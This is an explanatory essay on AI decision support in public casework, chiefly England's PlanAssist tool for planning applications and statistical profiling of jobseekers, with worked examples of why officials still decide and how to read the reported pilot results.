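# AI as decision support in planning and employment casework, and why officials still decide

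## How an administrative case is decided, and where AI can enter

An administrative decision is a public authority's legally binding ruling on what is lawful for a particular person or firm. Roehl's *Automated decision-making and good administration* (2023) gives the examples of granting an unemployment benefit and refusing permission to build a house. Authorities have automated routine decisions for decades. German offices began automating mass procedures in finance, social administration and personnel in the 1960s, according to *Germany* (2026), Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's survey of the country's law on automated decisions.

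More recent software is used in cases that call for judgement. It summarises files, estimates how likely a jobseeker is to stay out of work, proposes an outcome or drafts a report. One example is England's PlanAssist, a tool for planning applications. Such software is decision support as long as an official makes the decision. Under full automation, an authority issues a decision with legal effect without any official considering the individual case. The official who handles a case is the case officer, called a planning officer in planning and a caseworker in employment services.

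### From application to appeal

Suppose a family in England wants to add a two-storey extension to the back of its house. It sends the council a householder application, which is used in England to request planning permission to extend or alter a single home. Staff first check that the form, drawings and fee have arrived, a step planners call validation. The UK government's guidance *Determining a planning application* gives the council eight weeks to decide a valid application (thirteen for a major development), unless the applicant agrees in writing to a longer period.

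A planning officer then collects the facts. According to a guide from the RSPB, a bird conservation charity that often comments on applications, the officer usually visits the site, reads the comments from the public consultation and asks for more information if the file doesn't contain enough.

In planning, the consultation also serves as a hearing, where people affected by the decision can put their side. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, compared eleven legal systems and found that most of them treat participation as part of a fair procedure even when the process is partly automated. German law requires an authority that uses automatic equipment to take account of relevant facts from the person concerned that the automatic procedure would have missed.

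The officer must then follow the development plan, meaning the adopted planning policies for the area, unless "material considerations" justify a different decision. A consideration is material if it is relevant to a planning decision. East Cambridgeshire District Council's *Material planning considerations* lists effects on neighbours such as loss of light, loss of privacy and noise, along with highway safety and the building's design. A fall in the value of the house next door is not material, because the courts regard planning as concerned with land use in the public interest.

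The decision maker in a case has to identify which considerations are material and decide how much weight to give each one. Under English law, the courts have the final say on whether a consideration is material, but they leave its weight to the decision maker and intervene only if the result is unreasonable.

The planning officer writes all this up in an officer report, which sets out the facts and policies, how the officer weighed them, and a recommended outcome. Officers decide most applications themselves under powers delegated by elected councillors, who decide the rest in committee. A refusal notice must give full and precise reasons and name every relevant policy in the plan. An approval notice doesn't need to give reasons, but the papers behind it should show how the council reached its decision. The family can appeal if the council refuses the application or misses the deadline for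 deciding it.

A benefits office or an employment service follows much the same sequence with different forms. The amount left to decide once the facts are established varies enormously.

### Rule-bound and discretionary decisions

In a rule-bound decision, the outcome follows from the law once the official knows the facts. A student grant that depends on parental income is about as pure a case as one can find. Take some invented figures: the full grant is 6,000 euros a year, and it shrinks by 25 cents for every euro that the parents earn above 30,000. For an income *Y* above that threshold,

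$$\text{grant} = \max\bigl(0,\; 6000 - 0.25\,(Y - 30000)\bigr)$$

If a student's parents earn 40,000 euros, the formula reduces the grant to 3,500 euros, and every official with the same facts must reach that figure. The facts can be wrong, because of an old tax return or a recent divorce, but once they are corrected the official applies the same formula. The Netherlands automated its student grants and loans early, and Roehl notes that the scholars Bovens and Zouridis described the system in 2002.

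In a discretionary decision, the official weighs considerations and chooses among lawful outcomes. The decision on the home extension is discretionary. A policy might forbid "unacceptable" harm to a neighbour's daylight without giving a figure, so two competent officers can disagree about the same extension and both stay within the law.

An activation plan sets out what a jobseeker will do to find work and what help the employment service will give. The caseworker chooses from measures such as coaching, training or a work placement. Much of this judgement is prediction, such as whether a welding course will get this person a job and whether they will finish it. *Placement advisors as innovators*, a study of staff in Germany's employment service, found that advisers used their discretion to treat unemployed people as individuals even though this took more effort.

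German law makes this distinction a legal boundary. Under section 35a of the administrative procedure act, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion is freedom to choose the outcome, while a margin of assessment is freedom to judge whether the facts meet a vague condition. So far, only a few kinds of decision have been fully automated, mainly broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registrations. The Spanish region of Aragon similarly bars automated acts where the decision requires subjective criteria.

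The boundary is not always clear. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point to phrases such as "prevailing public interest", which a court can review in full. The authority therefore has no free choice in law, but no one can express such a phrase as a calculation. Conversely, a statute may grant discretion but the circumstances may leave only one lawful outcome, and German scholars think automation may be permissible in that case.

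### What makes a case complex

Cases can be difficult because the standards are vague. Lawyers call a term open-textured when its core meaning is clear but the law does not fix where it stops applying. The facts may also be disputed, as when a neighbour insists that an extension will shade her kitchen all winter and the applicant's drawings suggest otherwise. Officials may have to weigh interests that cannot be measured in the same unit, such as one family's need for a bedroom and another's wish for a garden that is not overlooked. Often the evidence does not exist until someone visits the site or talks to the person concerned.

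*Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025), which compares four areas of Danish administration, gives a clear example of the last of these. In one area, work retention, municipal caseworkers assess whether people can return to work after a long illness. Software assembles the data and suggests the next procedural step, but officials handle every case and speak with the people concerned fairly often, online and in person. In sickness benefit, software makes most decisions alone. Volume cannot explain the difference, because work retention produces about 120,000 decisions a year and sickness benefit about 40,000.

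Roehl and Crompvoets also rate the complexity of whole policy areas. An area is "professionally" complex to the extent that the people involved disagree about what causes what, and "politically" complex to the extent that they disagree about which results they want. Work retention rates high on both and sickness benefit low on both. This distinction is a useful addition to the list above because it separates not knowing what will work from not agreeing on the goal. More data might help people learn what will work, but it is hard to see how it would help them agree on the goal.

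Governments can also make cases simpler by rewriting the law. In 2018 the Danish government reached an agreement to draft new legislation with "objective" criteria in place of "subjective" ones wherever possible, so that software could process the cases. Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt (2020), in *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*, object that this policy rests on a mistaken view of discretion as one official's arbitrary choice. In the Danish child protection cases they studied, colleagues exercised discretion together, through consultation and skill. Their evidence comes from one demanding field and cannot show that every discretionary criterion should be kept, but it suggests that removing a criterion may also end the discussion involved in applying it.

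### Three kinds of software

**Coded rules** are the oldest kind. Programmers write the law's conditions into software, which turns structured facts (income, dates, household size) into an amount or a yes or no. The OECD's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence in Social Security* describes a current example from Catalonia, where the law obliges energy companies to keep supplying poor households that cannot pay. Each month, each company sends the municipality a list of customers in arrears. Civil servants upload the list to a shared platform, which fetches the households' social and economic data from other authorities, checks the data against the eligibility criteria and produces a pre-filled report. The same inputs always give the same result. The process is not fully automatic, because households must consent to parts of the data exchange.

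A rule can be easy to read and still be unfair. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a benefit rule that excludes anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral but may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave.

**Statistical prediction** works from past cases. Developers choose an outcome to predict, and a computer finds the combination of recorded characteristics that best fits what happened before. The output is a score or a category. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect using logistic regression, a standard method that estimates a probability *p* as

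$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

Each *x* is a recorded characteristic, and each *b* is the weight estimated for it from historical data. An auditor can read the weights and see which characteristics raise a score. More elaborate methods, such as neural networks, can predict better from complicated data, but even experts cannot follow how they reach a particular result. Employment services use statistical profiling to estimate how likely a jobseeker is to remain unemployed and to sort people accordingly. The estimate describes how people with similar records fared, so it may not account for the fact that this jobseeker has just lost the use of a car.

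**Language models** take in text, and often images, and produce text. A developer trains the model on a huge general collection, and an authority then steers it with ordinary written instructions, so it can work on material that coded rules cannot use, such as objection letters, medical statements or an architect's description of a scheme. It can summarise a file, answer questions about it or draft a report. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. They also describe New York's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and they fault the city for not testing the system enough on its subject matter. Models have improved a great deal since that case in 2024, but this criticism does not depend on the model's age. The newest systems, called agents, combine a language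 model with tools that let it look things up and carry out several steps in a row.

Because these tools differ, a finding about risk scores may not apply to drafting tools. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 prominent papers on AI in government and judged that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

### How much of the case the software handles

Any of the three kinds can play a small or large part in a case. Roehl's 2023 article distinguishes software that presents data, software that also suggests a decision, and software that decides. Roehl's earlier chapter, *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (2022), has six types, from "minimal automation" to "autonomous decisions". Sorting by task makes it easier to see at which steps software enters a case.

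| Task | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | Collects facts from files and registers | Catalonia's platform fetches household data |
| Checking | Tests the facts against fixed requirements | The same platform applies the eligibility criteria |
| Scoring | Attaches a number or category to a person or case | Allegheny County's scale from 1 to 20 |
| Recommending | Proposes a next step or an outcome | Denmark's work-retention system suggests procedural steps |
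| Drafting | Writes a document for an official to use | A language model drafts an officer report |
| Deciding | Issues the decision itself | Germany's broadcasting fee notice |

The order of the rows does not reliably show how much the software influences a decision. An official who signs every draft unread has left the decision to the software, regardless of the written procedure, while a careful official may reject a recommendation in seconds. The same system can also do more of the work in some cases than in others. In the Danish areas with full automation, the software passes a case to an official when data are missing or the case needs discretion, and the case then returns to the software for further processing.

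### Where the official has stayed

Across the eleven legal systems in Ferrari Zumbini's comparison, automation is more common in data analysis, digital services and predictive checks than in fully automated decisions. Germany fits this pattern, since full automation has barely begun there but many fields already use decision support. Denmark has automated "simple" services and moved them to a central unit, while municipal staff still handle complex cases, according to Justesen's *Digital public services in Denmark*. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canada's federal register of AI lists 409 systems, 86% of them for internal use. It adds that the register obscures the human discretion involved in running these systems, so the figure is weak evidence about who decides.

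Decision support has spread into complex cases, while decisions without an official have stayed mostly with rule-bound ones. Complexity does not fully explain this difference. Roehl and Crompvoets rate property valuation, one of the four Danish areas, "very high" for professional complexity, above work retention. Yet it is one of the three areas in which they put full automation at 70 to 80% of decisions, out of some 1.7 million a year, although its system was still being introduced when they studied it. Part of the explanation may be where the facts come from. A valuation can draw on records of buildings and sales, but no register shows whether someone who has been ill for a year is ready to go back to work. Better records would not remove every obstacle, though. German legal scholars exclude planning acts from full automation because these acts require a balancing of interests, and that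 objection applies even when the file is complete.

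## AI in planning applications

England is trying out decision support on the kind of balancing decision that German scholars would exclude from full automation. PlanAssist compares a householder application with planning policy and the neighbours' comments, then drafts an officer report that recommends an outcome. A planning officer then decides. Several smaller tools do one job each, such as digitising old records or sorting consultation responses. Nearly all the published results concern speed, and it is much harder to find out whether the drafts are good.

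### From a tender to fifteen councils

PlanAssist began in a procurement contest. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) asked bidders to build a working prototype as part of their tender, and planners and other experts assessed the entries, according to MHCLG Digital's post *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026). Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty won. The government's June 2026 press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, puts the contract with the two firms and Google Cloud at £8.2 million. The tool was then called Augmented Planning Decisions, according to Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI speed up planning applications*.

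Testing started in May 2026 in three volunteer councils: Barnet and Camden in London, and Dorset in the south-west. In June the ministry expected to add nine or ten more if the tests went well. On 30 October it announced twelve, including Bristol, Newcastle, Westminster and Cumberland, bringing the total to fifteen. The Spanish news site OKDIARIO reports in *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %* that the twelve will join in three groups during a twelve-month phase on real applications. The government wants to offer the tool to all of England before the end of 2027, and councils will be free to decline it.

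Householder applications are the obvious place to start using AI in planning. They account for nearly 70% of the roughly 350,000 planning applications in England each year, and common projects such as loft conversions are much alike. The decision on each application is still discretionary, though.

### One loft conversion, step by step

Suppose a couple in one of the pilot council areas wants to convert the loft of their terraced house, which is in a conservation area. They plan to add a rear dormer, a structure with a window that projects from the slope of the roof. The steps in this example come from the developers' own descriptions, chiefly *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026, for Google DeepMind) and *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* (Maltby and Leow, 2026, for Faculty).

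The first step is validation, in which PlanAssist checks whether the couple has sent everything the council needs and shows the officer any gaps. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and works with forms, drawings, site maps and photographs. If the drawings include the proposed roof but not the existing one, the officer should see that on the first day, when the couple can still fix it easily.

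The next step is to identify the constraints, which are facts about a site that limit what its owner may build. If this house has a protected lime tree in the back garden, the software should report that as well as the conservation area. This is mostly retrieval, and it depends entirely on the council's records. The software will miss the tree if the order protecting it exists only on paper in a filing cabinet.

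PlanAssist then picks out the policies that apply, which may come from the national planning framework, the council's local plan and a neighbourhood plan. For each policy, it gives a provisional assessment of whether the scheme complies, with a citation that the officer can follow to the passage. A measurement from the drawing is enough to check some requirements, such as local guidance that a dormer sit at least 20 centimetres above the eaves. Measurement can't settle others that the plan might include, such as whether a roof extension respects the character of the area.

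Two neighbours have written to object. One says the dormer will look straight into her bathroom, and the other fears for the value of his house. The software summarises the main objections in each letter. The officer has to take the first neighbour's objection into account, because loss of privacy is a material consideration, but can set the second aside.

PlanAssist now recommends accepting an application, accepting it with conditions or declining it, and drafts the officer report, including reasons and proposed conditions. For the loft, it might recommend approval on condition that the dormer has frosted glass.

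The officer can open each step of the analysis to see what information it rests on, and can add to the draft, amend it or overrule it. On a site visit, the officer might find that the neighbour's bathroom window already has frosted glass, so the condition is pointless. The officer might also find that the dormer will be in full view of a street that none of the photographs show, and might then refuse an application that the software recommended approving.

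PlanAssist records its work at every stage, and Larter and Thacker describe this record as an audit trail. The record should be good evidence of which documents the system used. It is weaker evidence of why the system made its recommendation because, as Rystrøm and colleagues warn, a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

MHCLG Digital presents the tool as a way to reduce officers' administrative work, and insists that officers still balance the competing considerations. But the tool's drafts contain reasons and a recommended outcome, so the software has already produced one version of that balance before the officer starts. To recommend "approve with frosted glass", for example, it has to weigh the bathroom against the bedroom. Officers are free to weigh the considerations again from scratch, but the published results do not show whether busy officers will.

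### What the October results measure

The government and Google DeepMind announced at the end of October 2026 that PlanAssist had cut the time officers spend assessing householder applications by 58% in the three pilot councils, and that officers had approved more than 70% of its reports without changing them.

Even the first figure, 58%, is less certain than it looks. The summary of Larter and Thacker (2026) in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* gives a cut of "up to" 58%, while OKDIARIO found both "up to 58%" and an average of 58% in the same post. If 58% was the best result, the average must have been lower, perhaps much lower.

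Neither announcement gives the number of applications, how the saving was measured or how many mistakes the system made, as OKDIARIO also points out. A few dozen straightforward cases would be much weaker evidence than several hundred unselected ones. Officers' estimates from memory of how long a report used to take can differ from timed measurements. The reported saving may also leave out the time spent checking the draft, and a system that writes quickly but needs slow checking may save very little.

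All the figures come from organisations with a stake in the project. No independent evaluation had appeared when the results came out, and none seems to have appeared in the five weeks since. The closest thing to outside scrutiny is an inquiry by the planning committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that holds the city's mayor to account. The committee was still investigating AI in planning in late November, according to the Assembly's notice *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026).

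The second result does not show that at least 70% of the reports were accurate. An officer may leave a report unchanged because it is right or because they missed its errors, and may rewrite a sound report because they dislike its tone.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *e* be the share of drafts that contain a serious mistake, *d* the share of those mistakes that officers notice and correct, and *s* the share of sound drafts that officers edit anyway. Then

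$$\text{share unchanged} = (1-e)(1-s) + e(1-d)$$

The announced share of drafts left unchanged, about 72%, is compatible with either a good system or a poor one. In a hypothetical council with a good system and careful officers, 5% of drafts contain a serious mistake, and officers catch 80% of those and edit 25% of the sound drafts. In another with a poor system and hurried officers, 25% of drafts contain a serious mistake, and officers catch only 20% of those and edit 30% of the sound drafts. Both councils leave about 72% of drafts unchanged, but one application in a hundred goes through on a mistaken report in the first, compared with twenty in a hundred in the second.

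Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, raises the share of outputs that officials leave unchanged and makes their decisions worse. A rise in that share over the next twelve months would therefore not, by itself, be a good sign.

Omissions are probably the hardest mistakes to catch. An officer can click on a citation in the draft to check it, but if the software failed to retrieve a policy, the officer has to remember that the policy exists. A planner who has worked in the same borough for a decade probably will, but a new recruit may not.

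A better test would have planners decide the same applications without seeing the drafts, then compare their decisions with those made using the drafts. Because the decision is discretionary, the test would also need two planners on each case to measure how often planners disagree. Researchers could also plant errors in some drafts and count how many of them officers find. Appeals are a poor substitute because in England the applicant can appeal against a refusal but neighbours cannot appeal against an approval, so a system that erred towards approving everything would lead to hardly any appeals.

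### Officer hours and weeks of waiting

The government aims to cut the average householder case from eight weeks to four. PlanAssist's "58% less assessment time" refers to hours of an officer's work, but most of the eight weeks is spent waiting, so the figure does not show that PlanAssist has met the target.

In an invented but plausible case, the council spends a week checking and registering a loft application. The consultation then runs for an assumed three weeks, which software cannot shorten. The file waits another three and a half weeks for an officer to be free. The assessment takes the officer six hours, spread over half a week because of the site visit and a manager's approval.

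A 58% cut reduces the six hours to about two and a half. That saves the officer roughly half a working day, or a tenth of a week, so the couple gets its decision after 7.9 weeks instead of eight.

Even if the 58% cut applied to everything outside the three-week consultation, the other five weeks would shrink only to 2.1, for a total of 5.1 weeks. To reach four weeks, everything outside the consultation would have to fit into one week, a cut of 80%.

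The saved hours can help indirectly, by shortening the queue. An application's waiting time is roughly the length of the queue divided by the number of applications the team finishes each week. If 70 applications are waiting and the team receives and finishes 20 a week, each one waits three and a half weeks. If the tool lets the team finish 25 a week, the queue shrinks by five a week and disappears after fourteen weeks. Those 25 applications would take about 63 hours a week at two and a half hours each, compared with 120 hours for 20 applications at six hours each. The team could therefore clear its backlog and still have hours left for larger schemes, provided the 58% time saving is achieved in practice and the council doesn't respond by cutting posts.

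| Stage (weeks) | Now | 58% fewer assessment hours | Queue cleared as well | Faster checking too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and registering | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Consultation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Waiting for an officer | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Assessment and approval | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **8.0** | **7.9** | **4.4** | **3.9** |

Four weeks is possible on these figures, but only if nearly everything goes right. A late reply from the highways department or a request for revised drawings would use up the spare time at once.

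Better applications would help too. Many applicants apply through Planning Portal, whose *Better prepared applications less avoidable rework* (2026) calls invalid applications a significant source of avoidable handling and notes that many of the causes recur each year. The service planned to add checks from October 2026 that catch missing information before submission. A family whose first application is invalid also waits longer than the official figures suggest, because the eight-week limit applies only to valid applications.

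The claims about freeing officers for bigger schemes contain a similar slip. Householder cases make up nearly 70% of *applications*, but MHCLG Digital puts them at around 70% of an officer's *workload*, which would be surprising because a housing estate takes far more work than a conservatory. If householder cases take six hours and all others average thirty (invented figures again), householder cases take up about 32% of the hours. Cutting those hours by 58% would free 18% of officers' casework time, compared with 41% on the ministry's figure.

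### Tools for single steps

**Extract** turns scanned documents and maps into structured data for three kinds of record: conservation areas, tree preservation orders, and Article 4 directions. An Article 4 direction removes an owner's usual right to make certain changes without applying for planning permission. The government's Incubator for AI built Extract with the ministry's digital planning team, and every council in England can now use it free of charge.

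Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit* describes a two-stage process. Language models first extract details such as dates and locations from the text. Image-analysis software then traces the boundary on the old map, giving the council a shape it can place on a digital map.

There is better evidence for Extract than for PlanAssist. MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026) reports that digitising one record by hand can take an officer up to two hours, and that Extract digitises some kinds of document in two minutes. Users check everything it produces, and in about two thirds of cases they needed to make only minor edits.

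The official *Extract evaluation*, which drew on research with more than 30 planning authorities and over 400 digital records, estimates that Extract cuts the total time councils spend creating records by about half. That is much less than the 98% cut implied by going from two hours to two minutes. Checking plausibly explains the difference. If a record that once took two hours now takes two minutes to process and an hour in total, an officer spends the other 58 minutes reviewing and correcting it. The evaluation concludes that Extract often produces a good draft but is not suitable as an automated solution. This is sobering because the task involves no discretion, since the council has already decided where a conservation area's boundary lies.

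The national claims for Extract also need some care. According to the June press release, Extract will slash the 250,000 hours a year that officers spend checking old documents by hand, and the average council is expected to save about 255 hours. Across the 317 councils that Maltby and Leow count, that would come to about 81,000 hours, which is worthwhile but only roughly a third of the total.

Extract supplies some of the records PlanAssist uses in its constraints check. An undetected error in those records could reappear in every report on the affected street, and an officer who reads "no protected trees" would have little reason to doubt it.

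PlanX and the Back Office Planning System are mostly ordinary software. Applicants use PlanX to find out whether they need permission and to submit an application with the right information, and officers use the Back Office Planning System to process it. Councils designed both with the ministry's support. Submitting a case as structured data avoids a round of exchanging PDFs, which is why MHCLG Digital's *Transforming planning with PlanX and new funding to help local planning authorities* (2026) emphasises getting applications right when they are first submitted.

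Barnet, Camden, Lambeth and Medway have been testing the two together with a public register of applications. MHCLG Digital's *Advancing digital planning* (2025) describes these pilots as the first use of all the products together in live conditions. The councils introduced them cautiously. According to Open Digital Planning, the network of councils behind the products, Barnet began in November 2024 with selected agents and only lawful development certificates. These confirm that a proposal needs no planning permission or that an existing use is lawful. They were a sensible place to start because the decision depends on facts and law and doesn't involve weighing planning merits.

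**PlanAI** supports work on local plans rather than individual applications. A council must consult on a new local plan, and officers may have to read, group and summarise thousands of responses. This takes a planning team weeks before analysis can begin, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot, supported by the ministry, to explore whether AI can free officers to do the analysis.

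Experience with Extract suggests that checking will take up some of the time the software saves. A language model is fastest at sorting, but an officer who wants to know whether its summary is fair has to read at least some of the letters. The stakes are also higher than for one loft conversion, because the finished plan will govern thousands of later decisions.

Some councils are buying their own tools. Leeds City Council is piloting Xylo Core, a commercial system for processing planning applications, as a proof of concept, and will move to a full procurement if the pilot succeeds. The council states in the government's register of algorithmic tools that it keeps control over all planning decisions.

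Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the planning service for Cambridge and the surrounding district, asked the public and stakeholders about AI in planning. Its *Public and stakeholder consultation on the use of artificial intelligence in planning* reports that low trust was the most common theme in both groups. The public was more receptive than stakeholders, as long as the process was transparent and people did the checking throughout. This may seem surprising, since stakeholders presumably know the system's delays better.

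### Objections written with AI

Residents also use language models. Maltby and Leow report that AI tools now generate complaints about planning applications and that officers receive more of them than ever. Haycock (2026) adds in *AI In Planning Casework*, a commentary from the law firm Burges Salmon, that several products now exist specifically for writing planning objections. The submissions the firm sees are often extremely long, with factual errors and no declaration of AI use.

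Councils can't ignore them. Legal 500's *Local Authority View* (2026), a legal bulletin for councils, describes the same trend in complaints, requests for personal data and letters threatening legal action. These may contain mistakes and wrong assumptions about the law, but the authority must still assess them on their merits. An officer can need half an hour to find the one relevant page among twelve that a resident produced with AI in a minute.

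AI also helps people who struggle to write planning objections. The process used to favour those who could write a confident letter or pay a consultant to do it. Someone with poor English, or no idea what a material consideration is, can now use AI to put a sound point in terms that an officer will recognise. Haycock accepts that AI can bring in people who would otherwise not have taken part.

The number of letters should not matter much, because one good argument can change a planning outcome, while a hundred weak ones have never carried much weight. Neighbours who would once have signed a single letter can now each send a slightly different version of it. Both PlanAssist and PlanAI offer to summarise these letters. If 99 letters complain about parking and one points out that the drawings put the boundary in the wrong place, a summary that ranks points by how often they appear will put the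 more important point last. Tests of these tools should therefore check whether rare points survive, since an average score for summary quality could easily hide their omission.

The Planning Inspectorate, the national body that decides planning appeals and examines major infrastructure projects, has rewritten its guidance on AI twice since 2024. In the first version, from September 2024, the Inspectorate asked parties to name any AI tool they used and its sources, and to label AI-generated content in the body of the document. In February 2026 it introduced a "golden rule" that makes each party responsible for the accuracy of its AI-generated material, and replaced the labels with a short statement.

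The current version dates from 23 September 2026. The statement must now confirm that the party used AI, explain what for and in which passages, and describe the party's checks. It no longer has to name the tool. If several experts contribute to a document, each expert who used AI should declare it separately. The guidance also asks members of the public to keep their submissions focused, because overuse of AI can stop an inspector from understanding the main points.

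The shift from labelling to responsibility seems sensible. So much writing has now passed through a language model at some stage that a label reveals little, whereas a signed statement gives the inspector someone to hold to account. On paper, improper use of AI can count as unreasonable behaviour, which may lead to an order to pay costs, and in an infrastructure case the examiners can reject a submission that doesn't disclose the use of AI. Haycock doubts that the latest changes add much to the existing controls.

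Under the guidance, a council or applicant that uses a tool like PlanAssist to summarise representations must still provide the originals. An inspector can then find details the summary left out, such as a misplaced boundary reported in the hundredth letter. But the guidance covers only evidence in the Inspectorate's cases, and most loft conversions never go to appeal. For those, the planning officer is the only person likely to compare the letters with the summary.

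### The officer as the only human check

The National Scheme of Delegation, which came into force in England on 31 October 2026, gave planning officers more of the responsibility for decisions. It sets in law which planning decisions officers make and which may go to a committee of elected councillors. Previously, each council set its own arrangements.

The scheme has two lists. Officers must decide everything on the first, which includes householder applications, minor commercial projects and developments of up to nine homes on small sites. A case on this list can't go to committee just because it is controversial, has drawn objections or a local councillor has called for a hearing (Lester Aldridge, *National Scheme Of Delegation*, 2026). Larger developments are on the second list. Officers normally decide those too, but a committee may take one if a senior officer and a nominated councillor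 agree that it raises an issue significant enough to justify it.

The loft conversion is on the first list. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions* (2026) gives dormers and side extensions as examples. There are a few exceptions, such as applications for work the owner has already done. The rules have no transitional period, so they also apply to applications that councils received before 31 October. Some councils have refused to amend their constitutions to match.

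The national scheme of delegation moves few decisions from councillors to officers, who already made about 96% of planning decisions in England, according to Mondaq's *The National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions*. But councillors tended to take the disputed cases. A contested extension could go to a public meeting, where a dozen councillors had the officer's report and the neighbour could tell them what was wrong with the report. Householder cases have now lost this second human check, just as software is starting to write the first draft of the report.

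The government says the scheme will make councils more consistent and leave committees free for significant proposals. The argument has some merit, because similar applications could go to an officer in one borough and to councillors in the next. Inside Housing's *Government delays planning committee reforms and promises review within two years* reports that individuals who responded to the consultation strongly opposed the scheme, mostly because they feared losing local democratic oversight. The housing secretary must publish a review by 31 October 2028. The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, calls for it a year earlier in *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact* (2026). The scheme and the objections to it have little to do with AI, but a review that ignored how officers now produce their reports would miss much of what has changed.

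In a June blog post, MHCLG Digital promised that a "human planning officer will always be involved in the decision-making process". According to the accompanying press release, a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment before any decision is made. The blog post also sets out a long-term goal of "near instant processing for routine decisions".

It is hard to see how both can hold. An officer needs at least an hour or two, and probably several days on the calendar, to read a draft, check its citations and look at the site. The ministry could interpret "involved" loosely, so that officers approve the rules the software applies and look only at the cases it flags, much as authorities elsewhere do when they issue instant permits. Routine cases would then be fully automated. The promise as worded in the press release would rule this out because it covers every assessment, but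 the blog post's wording might not.

"Processing" could also mean only the machine's share of the work, so that a complete draft is ready when the officer opens the file. This would keep the promise and is close to what PlanAssist already does, but the couple with the loft would still have to wait for the consultation to end and for the officer to become free. A decision within minutes of the application would require the government to drop the consultation for such cases or hold it before the couple applies. Otherwise the council would grant permission before the woman next door had seen the drawings of a window that overlooks her bathroom.

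## Scoring jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment

Employment services have used software in discretionary cases for about thirty years, far longer than England's planners have. Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, trace statistical profiling to the early 1990s and name systems in the United States and Australia as the first known cases. Many people who lose a job find another without much help. Profiling tries to predict who won't by comparing each new jobseeker with people who registered in the past. The service could then start helping those at risk in the first week instead of waiting a year to find out who they are.

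### From old records to a score

Suppose a 54-year-old warehouse worker registers as unemployed on a Monday. Developers did most of the work on her score long before she arrived.

Employment services start with the records of earlier jobseekers, whose outcomes they know. They then choose an outcome to predict, usually a yes or no, such as "still unemployed after twelve months". Twelve months is the most common cut-off, but Körtner and Bonoli report a range from 6 to 26 months. American services instead predict whether someone will use up their unemployment insurance. The choice matters because a person who takes a two-month job and then comes back may count as a success under one definition and a failure under another.

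The variables used to score jobseekers include age, education, occupation and past jobs, which come from registers. Developers often add the local unemployment rate, and some services also use a questionnaire about skills and job search.

The developers then fit a model, most often a logistic regression, the method behind Allegheny County's risk scores. It multiplies each recorded characteristic by its weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum, *z*, into a probability:

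$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the person will still be unemployed at the cut-off, and *e* is about 2.718. The sum *z* can take any value, and the formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1. To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make the known outcomes of the old cases most probable. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives a current example, a logistic regression with 28 characteristics from a 2% sample of Germany's administrative labour-market records. It includes a penalty on large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit quirks of the sample.

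With some invented weights, the warehouse worker's score is easy to work out by hand. Say *z* starts at −1.6, rises by 0.8 for anyone over 50 and by 0.05 for each month out of work in the past three years, and falls by 0.6 for a vocational qualification. She has twelve such months and a qualification, so

$$z = -1.6 + 0.8 + 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.8, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.8}} \approx 0.31$$

Without the qualification, her score would be 45%. This doesn't mean that the qualification cut her risk by 14 points, because people who finish vocational training may differ from those who don't in ways that no register records.

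Finally, the service sets a threshold. If it treats everyone at 30% or above as high risk, the warehouse worker goes into the high-risk group and might see a caseworker this week, while a man who scores 29% waits three months. Some services instead offer high-risk jobseekers less help, and this difference matters a great deal for whether the scores are fair.

### Moving the threshold

If 200 of 1,000 new jobseekers will stay unemployed for a year, the model at its current threshold correctly flags 120 of them (60%), misses 80, and wrongly flags 120 of the other 800 (15%). Half of the 240 people on the caseworkers' priority list would have found work anyway.

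Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row of the table shows the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same model.

| Threshold | Right flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (finds 30%, wrongly flags 4%) | 60 | 32 | 140 | 83% |
| Middle (finds 60%, wrongly flags 15%) | 120 | 120 | 80 | 80% |
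| Low (finds 80%, wrongly flags 30%) | 160 | 240 | 40 | 72% |

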